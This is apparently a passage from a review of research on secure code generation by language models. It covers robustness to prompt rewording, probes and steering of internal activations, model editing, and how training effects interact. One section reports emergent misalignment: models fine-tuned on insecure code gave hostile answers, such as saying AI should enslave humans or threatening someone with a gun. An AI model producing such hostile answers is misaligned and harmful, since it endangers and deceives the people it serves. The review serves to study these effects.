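In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested whether improvements hold when the wording changes, using SVEN, SafeCoder's version of CodeLlama-7B, and PromSec. PromSec doesn't retrain the model but repeatedly revises the prompt until a scanner finds nothing wrong with the code.

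For SVEN and SafeCoder, GPT-4o changed the comments in unfinished programs without changing the task. One version had almost no comments, another had only a short question, and a third used a beginner's informal question. A fourth reversed security advice, turning a reminder to check input into an instruction not to check it.

The first test used each method's own measure of security. SafeCoder's security pass rate was 89.0% with the original comments. It fell to 86–87% with few comments, a short question or a beginner's question, and to 80.6% with reversed advice. SVEN's rate fell from 93.7% by about 2 points with a short question, 9 with a beginner's question and 13 with reversed advice.

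The versions with few comments or a short question are fairer tests of phrasing, and they produced drops of only 2 or 3 points. The largest drops don't show that rephrasing alone brings the flaws back, because those prompts also steered the model toward the flaws. A model told to skip a check is following instructions when it leaves the check out, and the researchers had asked GPT-4o for beginner's questions that would lead to the vulnerability.

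With SVEN's insecure prefix, reversed advice raised the security pass rate from 35.2% to 46.3%. Unfamiliar wording may therefore weaken the effect of either prefix, rather than push the model specifically towards insecure code.

Tessa and colleagues next measured security and function together on Python tasks from the CodeSecEval benchmark. SVEN and SafeCoder made ten attempts at each of 67 tasks. Unit tests checked whether each program worked and avoided the flaw. A stricter rule, called "all agree" in the table, also required programs to pass checks by CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o. All figures are shares of the expected programs, so an attempt that produced no code counts as a failure.

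| Measure and wording | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL, original | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Did not work, original | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| Passed unit tests, original | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Passed unit tests, beginner's question | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Passed unit tests, reversed advice | 1.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| All agree, original | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |
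| All agree, beginner's question | 3.4% | 4.3% | 15.2% |
| All agree, reversed advice | 9.3% | 9.4% | 17.6% |

With the original wording, CodeQL's estimate was 7 to 21 times as high as the share that passed the unit tests. By the stricter rule, only 7% to 15.5% of programs were secure and functional before the rewording, and 3% to 17% were afterward. Two of the three methods scored slightly higher with reversed advice.

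The stricter "all agree" rates can't all be right, because they exceed the unit-test rates in every column, and a program that satisfies every check must also pass the unit tests. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the "all agree" rates are almost identical to the shares that GPT-4o alone judged secure, so the published table may contain GPT-4o's verdicts by mistake. The unit-test rates don't have this problem, and they fell for all three methods under both changes.

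Part of that fall came from missing output, which is a real problem for programmers but not the return of an old security flaw. With the beginner's question, SafeCoder produced code in only 45.7% of attempts, down from 73.4%. By CodeQL's estimate, the share of all attempts that produced secure programs fell from 64.8% to 37.3%. But among the programs SafeCoder did write, about 82% passed CodeQL's checks, compared with 88% before.

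Some of the tests seem unreasonable, which may partly explain the very low starting rates. One task calls for a function that loads a login token stored in Python's pickle format, but the test supplies a JSON token. It also accepts only one exact sentence as the response to a forged token. A program that follows the request therefore fails. In another case, PromSec produced correct code for creating an encryption key but left out the function that the test calls. That failure is fairer because the request named the function.

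The CodeGen models behind SVEN were weak at programming even before any security training, solving at most 19% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Tessa and colleagues didn't include the original models in the joint test, so the test can't show how much of the failure came from security training. It also can't show how a current model would respond to rewording after similar training.

### Weaknesses missing from the training data

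A developer can't collect examples of every weakness, so it matters whether training on some weaknesses helps with others. SafeCoder's training helped little with weaknesses it hadn't covered. DiSCo's training helped much more, although its data may still have included some of the same repairs under related CWE entries.

This kind of overlap makes several other results hard to interpret. *Secure-Instruct* (2025) describes fine-tuning CodeLlama-7B on examples written by a language model. The resulting model had a security pass rate of 70.6% on weaknesses covered by both its own training and SafeCoder's, and 69.2% on a full set of 44. These similar rates don't clearly show that the training transferred to new weaknesses, because the full set includes the shared weaknesses and may include others that only Secure-Instruct's data covered.

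*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* introduces a method that adds and subtracts sets of weight changes. On unseen weaknesses, this method did best in three of six models, but SafeCoder beat it by 19 to 30 points in two others. The researchers think SafeCoder's training data probably contained those weaknesses, in which case SafeCoder was not tested on unseen ones.

Training can also make a model worse. In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, researchers fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on C and C++ code covering 110 types of weakness and tested it on 40 types. The number of flaws rose from 30 to 50 or 58 (the paper gives both figures). A self-play method, in which the model also learns from its own attempts, reduced the number to 27. The researchers conclude that ordinary fine-tuning led the model to memorise particular repairs. They say the test covers unseen weaknesses, but some of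 these probably overlap with the 110 types in the training data.

Memorisation may also limit model editing, which changes selected weights directly. According to *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, edited models usually remained more secure than the originals on 17 types of weakness that the edits hadn't targeted, though the gains were often smaller than on the targeted types. The researchers suggest that an edit can become tied to the kind of code it was made for. CoSec, which relies on an auxiliary model, showed the reverse pattern. It gave small, unstable gains on the weaknesses in its training data but helped with unseen ones, perhaps because the auxiliary model had learned more general signs of insecure code.

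The best evidence of transfer comes from SecPI, in which training on injection flaws helped QwQ-32B with memory flaws, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues classed 27 types of weakness as injection flaws and 15 as memory flaws, and left out any training problem that involved both.

Another of their experiments suggests what carried over. They trained QwQ-32B on three sets of equal size, and in each case DeepSeek R1 considered possible weaknesses while solving the problems. Only one set consisted of problems that actually involved security:

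| Training problems | CWEval, secure-and-functional rate | Share of working programs that were secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Programming competition problems | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Practical problems without security risks | 55.8% | 83.4% |
| Practical problems with security risks | 62.2% | 87.5% |

Training on practical problems without security risks produced more than half of the full gain in secure, working code. These problems offered few flaws to repair, so the model probably learned mainly to look for flaws and then used repairs it already knew. Changes in its reasoning support this. After the full training, QwQ-32B's reasoning mentioned security in 100% of its attempts at CWEval tasks, up from 46% before training. It mentioned terms related to the relevant weakness in 52% of cases, up from 15%.

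The experiment with separate groups of weaknesses involved only one model, and the groups may not have been fully separate. Wang and colleagues filtered the problems, but DeepSeek R1's reasoning about an injection problem could still mention a memory weakness, if only to rule it out. QwQ-32B's training may therefore have included some reasoning about the weaknesses in the test.

This broader training also lowered QwQ-32B's LiveCodeBench score by 6.8 points. Almost all of the drop occurred within the first 437 training examples, as did most of the security gain. When QwQ-32B trained on its own reasoning instead of DeepSeek R1's, it lost only 3.6 points, but its gain in secure, working code on CWEval was smaller, at 8.6 points instead of 14.0.

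## Opacity: how far a flaw can be located inside a model

In the tests so far, researchers change a model's weights, ask it for programs and count the flaws, without examining how the weights produce them. If an ordinary software library contains an SQL injection flaw, anyone with the source code can change the line responsible and look up everything that calls it. A code generator's habit of writing SQL injections can't be traced to a single line, because it comes from billions of weights that also help the model write everything else.

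Some flaws in ordinary software also can't be traced to a single line of code. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, give the example of Spectre, a vulnerability revealed in 2018 in which several pieces of software and hardware, each working correctly, combined to leak secret data. Engineers could still examine each piece separately and explain what it did, but they mostly can't do this with a model's weights.

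### Two kinds of opacity

Gonze calls code generators opaque, which could mean that outsiders lack access to them. Ji and colleagues note that developers often disclose little or nothing about which code they used for training, or whether they tried to make it more secure. Many companies also keep their models' weights private. This opacity is a company's choice, and some developers are more open. For example, several open models were trained on The Stack, a public collection of code in 358 programming languages.

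It could also mean that nobody understands how the weights produce a particular line of code, even with access to all the weights and training data. Since a model's developer usually does the retraining, this lack of understanding matters more for Gonze's argument than lack of access.

Several recent experiments have located flaws inside a model, though much less precisely than a line number would. These results contradict the strongest form of the opacity claim, that nobody can locate a flaw inside a model at all.

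### Signals of insecure code

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the weights, activations change with every token, so they can reveal something about how the model is handling the code. Researchers often study them by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether the code is secure, from the activations alone.

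Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, used SVEN's pairs of flawed and repaired programs to compare models' answers about vulnerabilities with probes of their activations. When asked whether a program was vulnerable, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder models of several sizes did about as well as chance, even with a description of the weakness and four solved examples in the prompt. Larger models were not reliably better. Probes that read the same models' activations were considerably more accurate, although each was trained on only about 50 to 150 programs. This means the activations contained information about the flaws that was missing from the models' answers.

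A probe might succeed partly by detecting longer programs, though, because a repaired program often contains an extra check. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, largely avoided this problem by building 48,000 pairs of programs that differ in a single decision about cryptography, such as whether to use SHA-256 or the outdated SHA-1. For each pair, they subtracted the average activations of the insecure program from those of the secure one. The resulting list of numbers, called a direction, describes how the activations change when someone repairs the flaw.

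In five models with 7 to 16 billion weights, the same mistake gave similar directions in different programming languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 to 0.69, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Different mistakes in the same language gave only 0.10 to 0.13. The directions therefore seem to depend more on the mistake being fixed than on the language. Part of the similarity across languages may be superficial, since the name "SHA256" looks much the same in Java and Python.

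*SAGE* (2026), a paper on vulnerability detection, gives a less optimistic account. It describes the signals of vulnerabilities as weak next to strong features such as syntax, and hard to separate with simple linear methods. Both results may be right, since Lu and colleagues used programs built around one decision, and a flaw in a large real program probably produces a weaker signal.

### Whether models recognise flaws that they still write

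Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for such signals in code as models generate it. They gave each model pairs of snippets labelled A and B, one secure and one insecure, and recorded the activations for each answer. The average difference between the two answers' activations gave a security direction, and about 50 pairs were enough to find it. They then measured how closely the activations at each token of a program aligned with that direction. In their example, the alignment was highest in a secure function for storing passwords and strongly negative in a version that used MD5, an outdated method.

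They conclude that models are often aware of vulnerabilities while writing them, but the measurement shows only that the activations carry a signal correlated with insecure code. That signal may not affect which token the model generates next. It might also appear too late to prevent the flaw, only after the model has written "MD5", a name that often comes with warnings in public text.

Asking models about their own code gives mixed results. According to *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025), two models with 7 and 8 billion weights detected 92% of the vulnerabilities in programs they had written. That figure is recall, and a model that called every program vulnerable would reach 100%. Yu and colleagues, who found that models did about as well as a coin toss, also counted errors on secure programs. Newer systems are much better at finding vulnerabilities. *LLMs + Security = Trouble*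 points out that tools based on language models now find unknown vulnerabilities even in software that human experts have examined closely, while generated code remains insecure.

These results fit Kabanov's finding that models could often name the protection they had left out. Retraining may therefore only need to make a model apply information it already contains when it writes code, as SecPI seems to have done. A developer can't check a repair by asking the model about the flaw, because the model may have answered correctly before retraining.

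### Finding the parts that drive a flaw

The part of a model where researchers can detect a flaw isn't necessarily the part that causes it. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) compared the two across Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The comparison used 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs that the model had written.

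They trained a probe on each head, then measured each head's influence by switching it off. With the head off, they fed the model a safe program and a vulnerable one and calculated how probable it found each:

margin = average log(p) per token of the safe program − average log(p) per token of the vulnerable program

effect of a head = margin with the head off − margin with the head on

Suppose the margin is normally 0.10 and falls to 0.04 when one attention head is turned off (the numbers are invented). The effect is −0.06, so the head had been favouring the safe program.

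The heads' rankings by influence and by probe accuracy were unrelated. For each of five weaknesses, the most influential head ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. Yan and Yao switched off only the 256 heads with the best probes, so the most influential heads overall may be among the other 768. They also switched heads off one at a time, which can't reveal heads that work together or replace each other.

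The probes' accuracy also depended on the weakness. For improper certificate validation (CWE-295), in which a program fails to check whom it is connecting to, probes on 960 heads were at least 65% accurate. For path traversal, no probe on a single head reached that accuracy, although a probe on a whole layer could still detect the flaw.

### Steering a model away from a flaw

If a direction in the activations really influences security, pushing the model along it should change the code. This is called steering:

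new activations = activations + strength × direction

Steering tests whether researchers have found something that controls the flaw, though it isn't retraining because it leaves the weights unchanged. Wendlinger and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete a program that records a share purchase in a database. The model pasted the user's text into the SQL command when they steered it against the security direction, and wrote a parameterised query when they steered it along that direction. The secure version also stored the extra value "buy", so steering had changed more than the flaw.

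On a benchmark of 91 tasks, steering raised the secure-and-functional rate of all six models tested by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite gained the most, rising from 52.8% to 60.3%.

Lu and colleagues combined their ten kinds of cryptographic mistake into one direction per model. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along this direction raised the share of programs that made the secure choice from 62.1% to 77.1%. The share that were both secure and valid, meaning that the code also parsed or compiled and made the required calls, rose from 47.5% to 57.2%. The researchers didn't test whether the programs did their job. Doubling the steering strength lowered the share of secure and valid programs in four of the five models. Steering still made all five models more secure when Lu and colleagues calculated the direction without the kind of mistake being tested, so the repairs of different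 mistakes have something in common inside the model.

Yan and Yao found that pushing towards safety often made the code work less well. They therefore added a second direction, calculated from safe programs that worked and safe programs that didn't, and applied each direction at the heads with the most influence on it. The results varied widely by weakness:

| Weakness | Vulnerable, original | Vulnerable, steered | Correct, original | Correct, steered |
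|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 30.0% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 3.9% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 37.2% | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 94.1% |

(Unsafe deserialisation means loading stored data in a way that lets a malicious file run commands. CodeQL judged security, and GPT-4.1 judged correctness.)

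Yan and Yao didn't count the programs that were both safe and correct, but the table is enough to work out limits on their share. For cross-site scripting, the share was at most 45% for the original model and at least 78% with steering. But each row covers only 51 to 70 tasks, and the researchers chose the best settings for each weakness on those same tasks. With settings chosen on separate data, steering still beat the original model on four of the five weaknesses.

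The choice of heads mattered most for cross-site scripting. When Yan and Yao applied the safety direction alone to heads with accurate probes, the share of vulnerable code fell only from 54.9% to 52.9%. Applying it to influential heads lowered the share to 17.6%. For unsafe deserialisation, both choices worked well.

Steering may work best when most repairs of a weakness look alike. Programmers usually fix unsafe deserialisation by replacing one function with another, so the average difference between flawed and repaired programs is clear. Repairs of path traversal vary more, so the average may not describe any particular repair. Yan and Yao suggest this explanation, but five weaknesses are too few to test it.

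Yu and colleagues tried to limit the side effects by steering only when a probe indicated that the model was about to write code with a particular weakness. They report that this made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's code 8.9% more secure and raised its HumanEval score by 2.1%. Steering directions from one model often improved another model's code too, for example among the Qwen2.5 models. If repairs can move between models, developers could keep adding to a shared set of them, which they can't do with retrained weights. However, similar models from one company are an easy case for transfer.

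*SoK* reaches a more cautious conclusion about methods that intervene while a model writes code, including steering. These methods can help when the model is already close to a correct and secure answer, but they don't give it new abilities, and applying them too strongly disrupts the program's function.

### Retraining only selected neurons

In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used internal signals to decide which weights to retrain. They asked a model to label code snippets as secure or insecure, then calculated how strongly its error depended on each neuron. (A neuron here is one row of a table of weights, which produces one number in a layer's output.) They selected the 50 neurons with the strongest effect in each layer, froze all other weights and fine-tuned the model on secure programs. Similar neurons shared an adjustment, so training had to set only 1.9 million numbers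 on average, compared with 9 billion in full fine-tuning.

Thang and colleagues tried this on six models with 4 to 14 billion weights. A small language model trained for the purpose judged whether the resulting code was secure, and two larger models repeated the assessment:

| Judge | C++, before | C++, after | Java, before | Java, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained as a judge | 32.8% | 87.6% | 57.2% | 77.6% |
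| Qwen3-14B | 35.1% | 87.5% | 59.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.1% | 75.5% | 66.7% | 71.5% |

With GPT-5.2, the strongest judge, the measured gain in C++ was little more than half the gain measured with the small judge, and the gain in Java was only 5 points. Scores on general reasoning and coding tests fell by about 1% on average, though coding scores fell more for two Qwen models.

None of the judges checked whether a program did what was requested, and some requests called for the flaw. In one printed example, the model is asked to copy a string that will overflow its buffer, the space reserved for it in memory. The retrained model departed from the request by adding a size check. That may be the better answer, but it doesn't show how the model handles an ordinary request.

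Thang and colleagues also retrained randomly chosen neurons to test whether the choice of neurons mattered. The results were worse by 24.0% in C++ and 14.9% in Java. Even if these figures are percentage points, retraining random neurons would have raised the C++ rate from about 33% to about 63%, more than half of the full gain. Choosing the most influential neurons helped, but much of the improvement didn't depend on finding them.

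### Editing and unlearning

Model editing comes closest to fixing a line in a library. It changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a particular request, ideally without affecting anything else. Researchers developed many of these methods for correcting facts, such as the name of a president. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) defines three requirements, which apply to the shop's flawed query as follows:

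- Reliability: the edited model writes a parameterised query for the request that the developer edited.
- Generalisation: it also does so when a programmer words the request differently.
- Locality: its answers to unrelated requests, such as one for code that sorts a list, don't change.

For code models, *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (2024) measures these by comparing the model's output with human-written code, and adds a fourth test of whether the model still writes fluently. Comparing text is a poor way to judge security. SafeCoder's secure and insecure programs for creating an RSA key differ in a single number, so the insecure one would score highly on text overlap.

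Each new repair to a code generator would also have to leave earlier repairs intact. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) tested successive edits on three models and found that performance collapsed in nearly every case. After successive edits with MEMIT, a well-known method, none of the three models could write code that compiled. Only two of the methods tested consistently avoided a complete collapse. Even single edits did more harm on new problems that used the edited programming function than on unrelated problems.

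The security edits described earlier did better than these edits, which weren't security repairs. But a developer who wanted to apply hundreds of small repairs over several years would need evidence that the model would still work properly afterward, and the results for successive edits suggest that it wouldn't.

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data. In code models, researchers have used it mainly to reduce leaks of memorised private information. *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested three methods on three models. The methods reduced direct leaks by up to 72%, and the study reports over 95% functional accuracy afterwards. However, the models then began to leak private information indirectly, through learned associations.

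A recurring flaw is probably harder to unlearn than a private record such as a password, which may appear in a few files. Unsafe SQL commands appear throughout public code, so there is no small set of examples to remove. The model must also learn what to write instead. SafeCoder's training addressed both problems by making the flawed tokens less probable and the secure ones more probable.

### What researchers can now explain

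Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, can't yet trace a flawed query back through the whole model. This is partly because models seem to store more concepts than each layer has numbers, so unrelated concepts overlap. Wendlinger and colleagues describe a common way to separate them, called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that spreads a layer's numbers, called activations, over a much longer list, ideally with one concept per number. Researchers then have to work out what each number in the list stands for.

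Finding the parts involved is also easier than explaining how they work together. Yan and Yao point out that their test ranks attention heads by influence but doesn't trace the connections between them. They mention an earlier study of code that looked at how models complete balanced parentheses, a much simpler task than assembling an SQL command. They also don't know whether their findings hold for models with 70 billion weights or more.

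Wendlinger and colleagues describe interpretability research as just beginning, and say their steering results are uncertain because the mechanisms are not known exactly. Better ways of separating overlapping concepts might show how far steering can go.

### Repairing a flaw without a full explanation

Developers don't need to locate a flaw to make it rarer. The training software uses the loss or reward to calculate an adjustment for every weight, whether or not anyone knows what that weight does. With SafeCoder, He and colleagues improved six models without looking inside any of them, and Thang and colleagues improved models even when they retrained randomly chosen neurons. Gonze is largely right that code generators are opaque, but it doesn't follow that they can't be repaired.

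Opacity makes it much harder to prove that a repair is complete. The maintainer of a software library can show that the flawed line is gone. With a model, retraining might lower the probability of a flawed query from 40% to 1% on every request in a test, but the probability could still be 40% on some untested request. If developers understood how the weights produce the query, they could look for such requests systematically. Without that understanding, they have to rely on tests that vary the wording, the task and the type of application.

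Developers could use internal signals to decide where to test more, for example when a probe flags programs that a scanner has passed. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because some flaws leave little for it to detect, as path traversal did in individual heads. None of these experiments identified a direction, a head or a set of neurons for log injection, one of the most persistent flaws from one release to the next.

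## Non-linear training: why its effects are hard to predict

In *Novel security risks from generated code*, Gonze calls retraining "a non-linear process". If training had simple, regular effects, a developer could measure what a few repairs do to a model and calculate the effects of others, so opacity would matter less.

In mathematics, a process is linear if doubling the input doubles the effect and two inputs together have the sum of their separate effects. Suppose training a model on 500 repairs of SQL injection raises its security pass rate by 10 points, and training it on 500 repairs of path traversal raises the rate by 6 (the numbers are invented). If training were linear, 1,000 repairs of SQL injection would raise the rate by 20 points, and the two sets of 500 together would raise it by 16.

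A developer would also like training on database code to change only the database code the model writes. The mathematical definition of linearity doesn't require this, since a linear process can have side effects too, but unexpected side effects are probably what makes retraining hardest to control. A test of Gonze's claim therefore has to check whether effects spread to other kinds of code, as well as whether they are proportional and add up.

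### More data, more or less effect

Security gains from secure-code training are not proportional to the number of training examples. SVEN's 803 pairs of programs raised StarCoder-1B's security pass rate by about 11 points, and the 465 pairs that He and colleagues added raised it by another 18. With SecPI, by contrast, most of QwQ-32B's security gain came from the first 437 examples.

Neither result makes retraining hard to plan. SafeCoder's new pairs covered many weaknesses that SVEN's didn't, so it makes sense that they helped more than you would expect from their number. Developers can also stop retraining when they see a gain level off. Non-linear training supports Gonze's conclusion only if developers can't foresee its effects.

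### From insecure code to hostile answers

Training a model on code can change how it answers questions unrelated to code. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with insecure solutions. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the user in these examples never asks for insecure code, and the assistant supplies it without a warning.

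The study later appeared in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

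The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected after seeing interesting answers to them. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure solutions. The other kept the insecure solutions, but the user asked for them for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set produced broad misalignment, so the insecure programs alone didn't explain the effect. The researchers suggested that it depended on whether the assistant's behaviour implied bad intentions.

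Dubiński and colleagues later repeated the educational control with GPT-4.1 and found that it could produce misaligned answers. The model gave almost none in response to ordinary questions, but when they presented the questions as material for a class, as in the training data, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. With GPT-4o, the educational framing produced only 0.3% misaligned answers.

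Emergent misalignment is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. They asked the models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship; after training on insecure code, it wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

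Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. Three other models did so in only one run, although the data were the same.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for eight smaller open models, with 4 to 70 billion weights. After training on insecure code, the models gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. They still showed changes on broader tests, notably more discriminatory answers.

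Across 13 harmful training sets, the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Newer models may be more robust, but Qwen3.8-27B may have hardly changed because the fine-tuning method left a large part of its unusual architecture untouched.

These experiments don't show that security repairs make a model hostile, because a developer who wants secure code trains the model in the opposite direction. The relevant comparison is the secure-code control, where GPT-4.1 stayed near zero. Schreiber and Goldstein do note some loss of alignment after secure-code training, which they treat as an ordinary effect of any narrow fine-tuning.

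Milder effects beyond the training target are well established in secure-code training. SecPI, for example, made QwQ-32B worse at ordinary programming problems but better at avoiding weaknesses it hadn't been trained on.

Emergent misalignment is another reason to keep insecure programs out of training data. Gonze recommends this in a post and calls it "a form of AI safety". Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code could still give misaligned answers when asked to format its reply as code. However, that code was deliberately insecure, and the accidental flaws that remain in a dataset such as DiSCo may not have the same effect.

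### Competing explanations

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains emergent misalignment through personas. On this account, models learn from their training text to behave like different types of people, some helpful and some careless or misleading. Training on wrong answers in one area can strengthen a misaligned persona, which then affects answers in other areas. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to this persona.

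A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that other patterns become weaker. When the researchers artificially strengthened some of these, the misaligned models improved. But weakening the same patterns in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so this weakening seems to be only part of the cause.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's earlier safety training. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that initially better-aligned models tended to lose more alignment. They caution that those models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

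Domingues and colleagues describe the question as unresolved. Researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training settings, so the results can't be compared directly. The answer matters to developers. If fine-tuning erodes earlier training, any narrow training carries some risk, including training on security repairs. But if the effect depends on the bad intentions that the examples imply, secure programs should be much safer to train on.

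### Sudden changes during training

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training to see when misalignment appeared. Training took about 40 steps of 128 examples each. The table gives the last saved step at which a model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. It also shows how much of the intended skill, writing insecure code, the model had learned by then.

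| Model and run | Last step without significant misalignment | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | 28 | 87.2% |

(Llama-3.1-70B did not become significantly misaligned in its first run.)

By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had trained on 1,024 of the 5,400 examples, about a fifth. It had already learned nearly everything it would learn about writing insecure code, with no measurable effect on its other answers. After step 8, this skill improved little, but misalignment rose sharply. Misalignment therefore did not grow in proportion to the data, and a test of coding skill alone would have missed the increase.

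The two runs of Qwen3-235B differed only in their random seed, yet one stayed aligned for twice as many steps as the other. A stopping point that was safe in one run might therefore not be safe in the next.

In earlier work on small models, Turner and colleagues (2025) found an even more abrupt change between aligned and misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned the models by training only a small add-on to the weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model and a set of risky financial advice. They tracked how sharply the add-on's weights changed direction from one step to the next.

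A spike appeared around step 200 in the first round of training but not when the training was repeated in later rounds, and such spikes didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. The evidence for an abrupt internal transition is therefore weak, even though misalignment appeared quickly in the model's answers.

Some of the suddenness may also come from how researchers count misaligned answers. In these studies, a language model typically scores each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. If an answer's score drifts from 40 to 35, 31 and then 29, alignment has declined gradually, but the count jumps from zero to one at the last step.

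Security tests can create the same impression. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token, and training raises the probability of the token that leads to secure code from 0.45 to 0.55, while the insecure one falls from 0.55 to 0.45. The weights have changed only a little, but the model now writes the secure version every time. The flaw could return as suddenly if later training moved the probabilities back. This is an inference, because the experiments on abrupt change used insecure code or bad financial advice, and none tracked the repair of a security flaw.

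### Training sets that affect each other

Developers normally combine many sets of examples, so they need to know whether the effects of those sets add up. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mix. They then asked each model the standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as code.

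| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary question | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary question | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when they made up only a tenth of the training data, the ordinary conversations almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions. They reduced misaligned answers much less when the question resembled the insecure training examples. Using 4.5 times as much insecure code raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in code format by less than three percentage points.

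Individual questions showed stranger patterns than these averages. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined as the share grew, while on others it appeared abruptly once the share passed a threshold. The researchers trained six models at several key proportions and found that the differences were too large to be due to chance.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that, in small models, clean examples can strengthen the effect of harmful ones instead of diluting it. A developer who tests each training set separately could therefore miss a problem that appears only when the sets are combined.

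There is less evidence on whether the effects of separate training runs add up when the training is for security repairs. He and colleagues trained a model on SVEN's pairs alone and on SVEN's pairs plus the new ones, but testing whether the effects add up would also require a model trained on only the new pairs. The collapse of code models after successive edits suggests that the effects may not add up, though those edits weren't security repairs. The method that adds and subtracts sets of weight changes suggests that the effects of different training runs do add up at least roughly, since it could hardly work otherwise.

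### Old successes lost in a higher average

A retrained model can do better on average and still fail at things it used to do correctly. Take 100 programming tasks, of which the original model solves 60. After retraining, the model solves 10 of the 40 it used to fail, but fails 8 of the 60 it used to solve:

| Invented count of 100 tasks | Solved after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before | 52 | 8 |
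| Failed before | 10 | 30 |

The model now solves 62 tasks. The average has risen by two points, but eight old successes are gone. Each of these losses is a regression, and the share of old successes lost is:

regression rate = tasks solved before but failed after ÷ tasks solved before

Here it is 8 ÷ 60, or 13%. To a programmer who relied on one of those eight tasks, the new model is worse.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured such losses in open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It compared five pairs of successive versions, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. Average accuracy rose in every pair, by 4 to 20 points.

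In the code results, each newer version failed some tasks that its older version had solved. On HumanEval, the older versions had solved 43 to 125 tasks, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of these. On MBPP, the older versions had solved 121 to 296, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40. Every newer version therefore failed at least 8% of the previously solved tasks on HumanEval and at least 5% on MBPP.

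One lost task asks how many collisions occur when *n* cars drive towards another *n* cars on the same road. Every car meets every car coming the other way, so the answer is *n* × *n*, which Qwen2.5 wrote. Qwen3's formula gives 3 collisions instead of 9 for three cars on each side.

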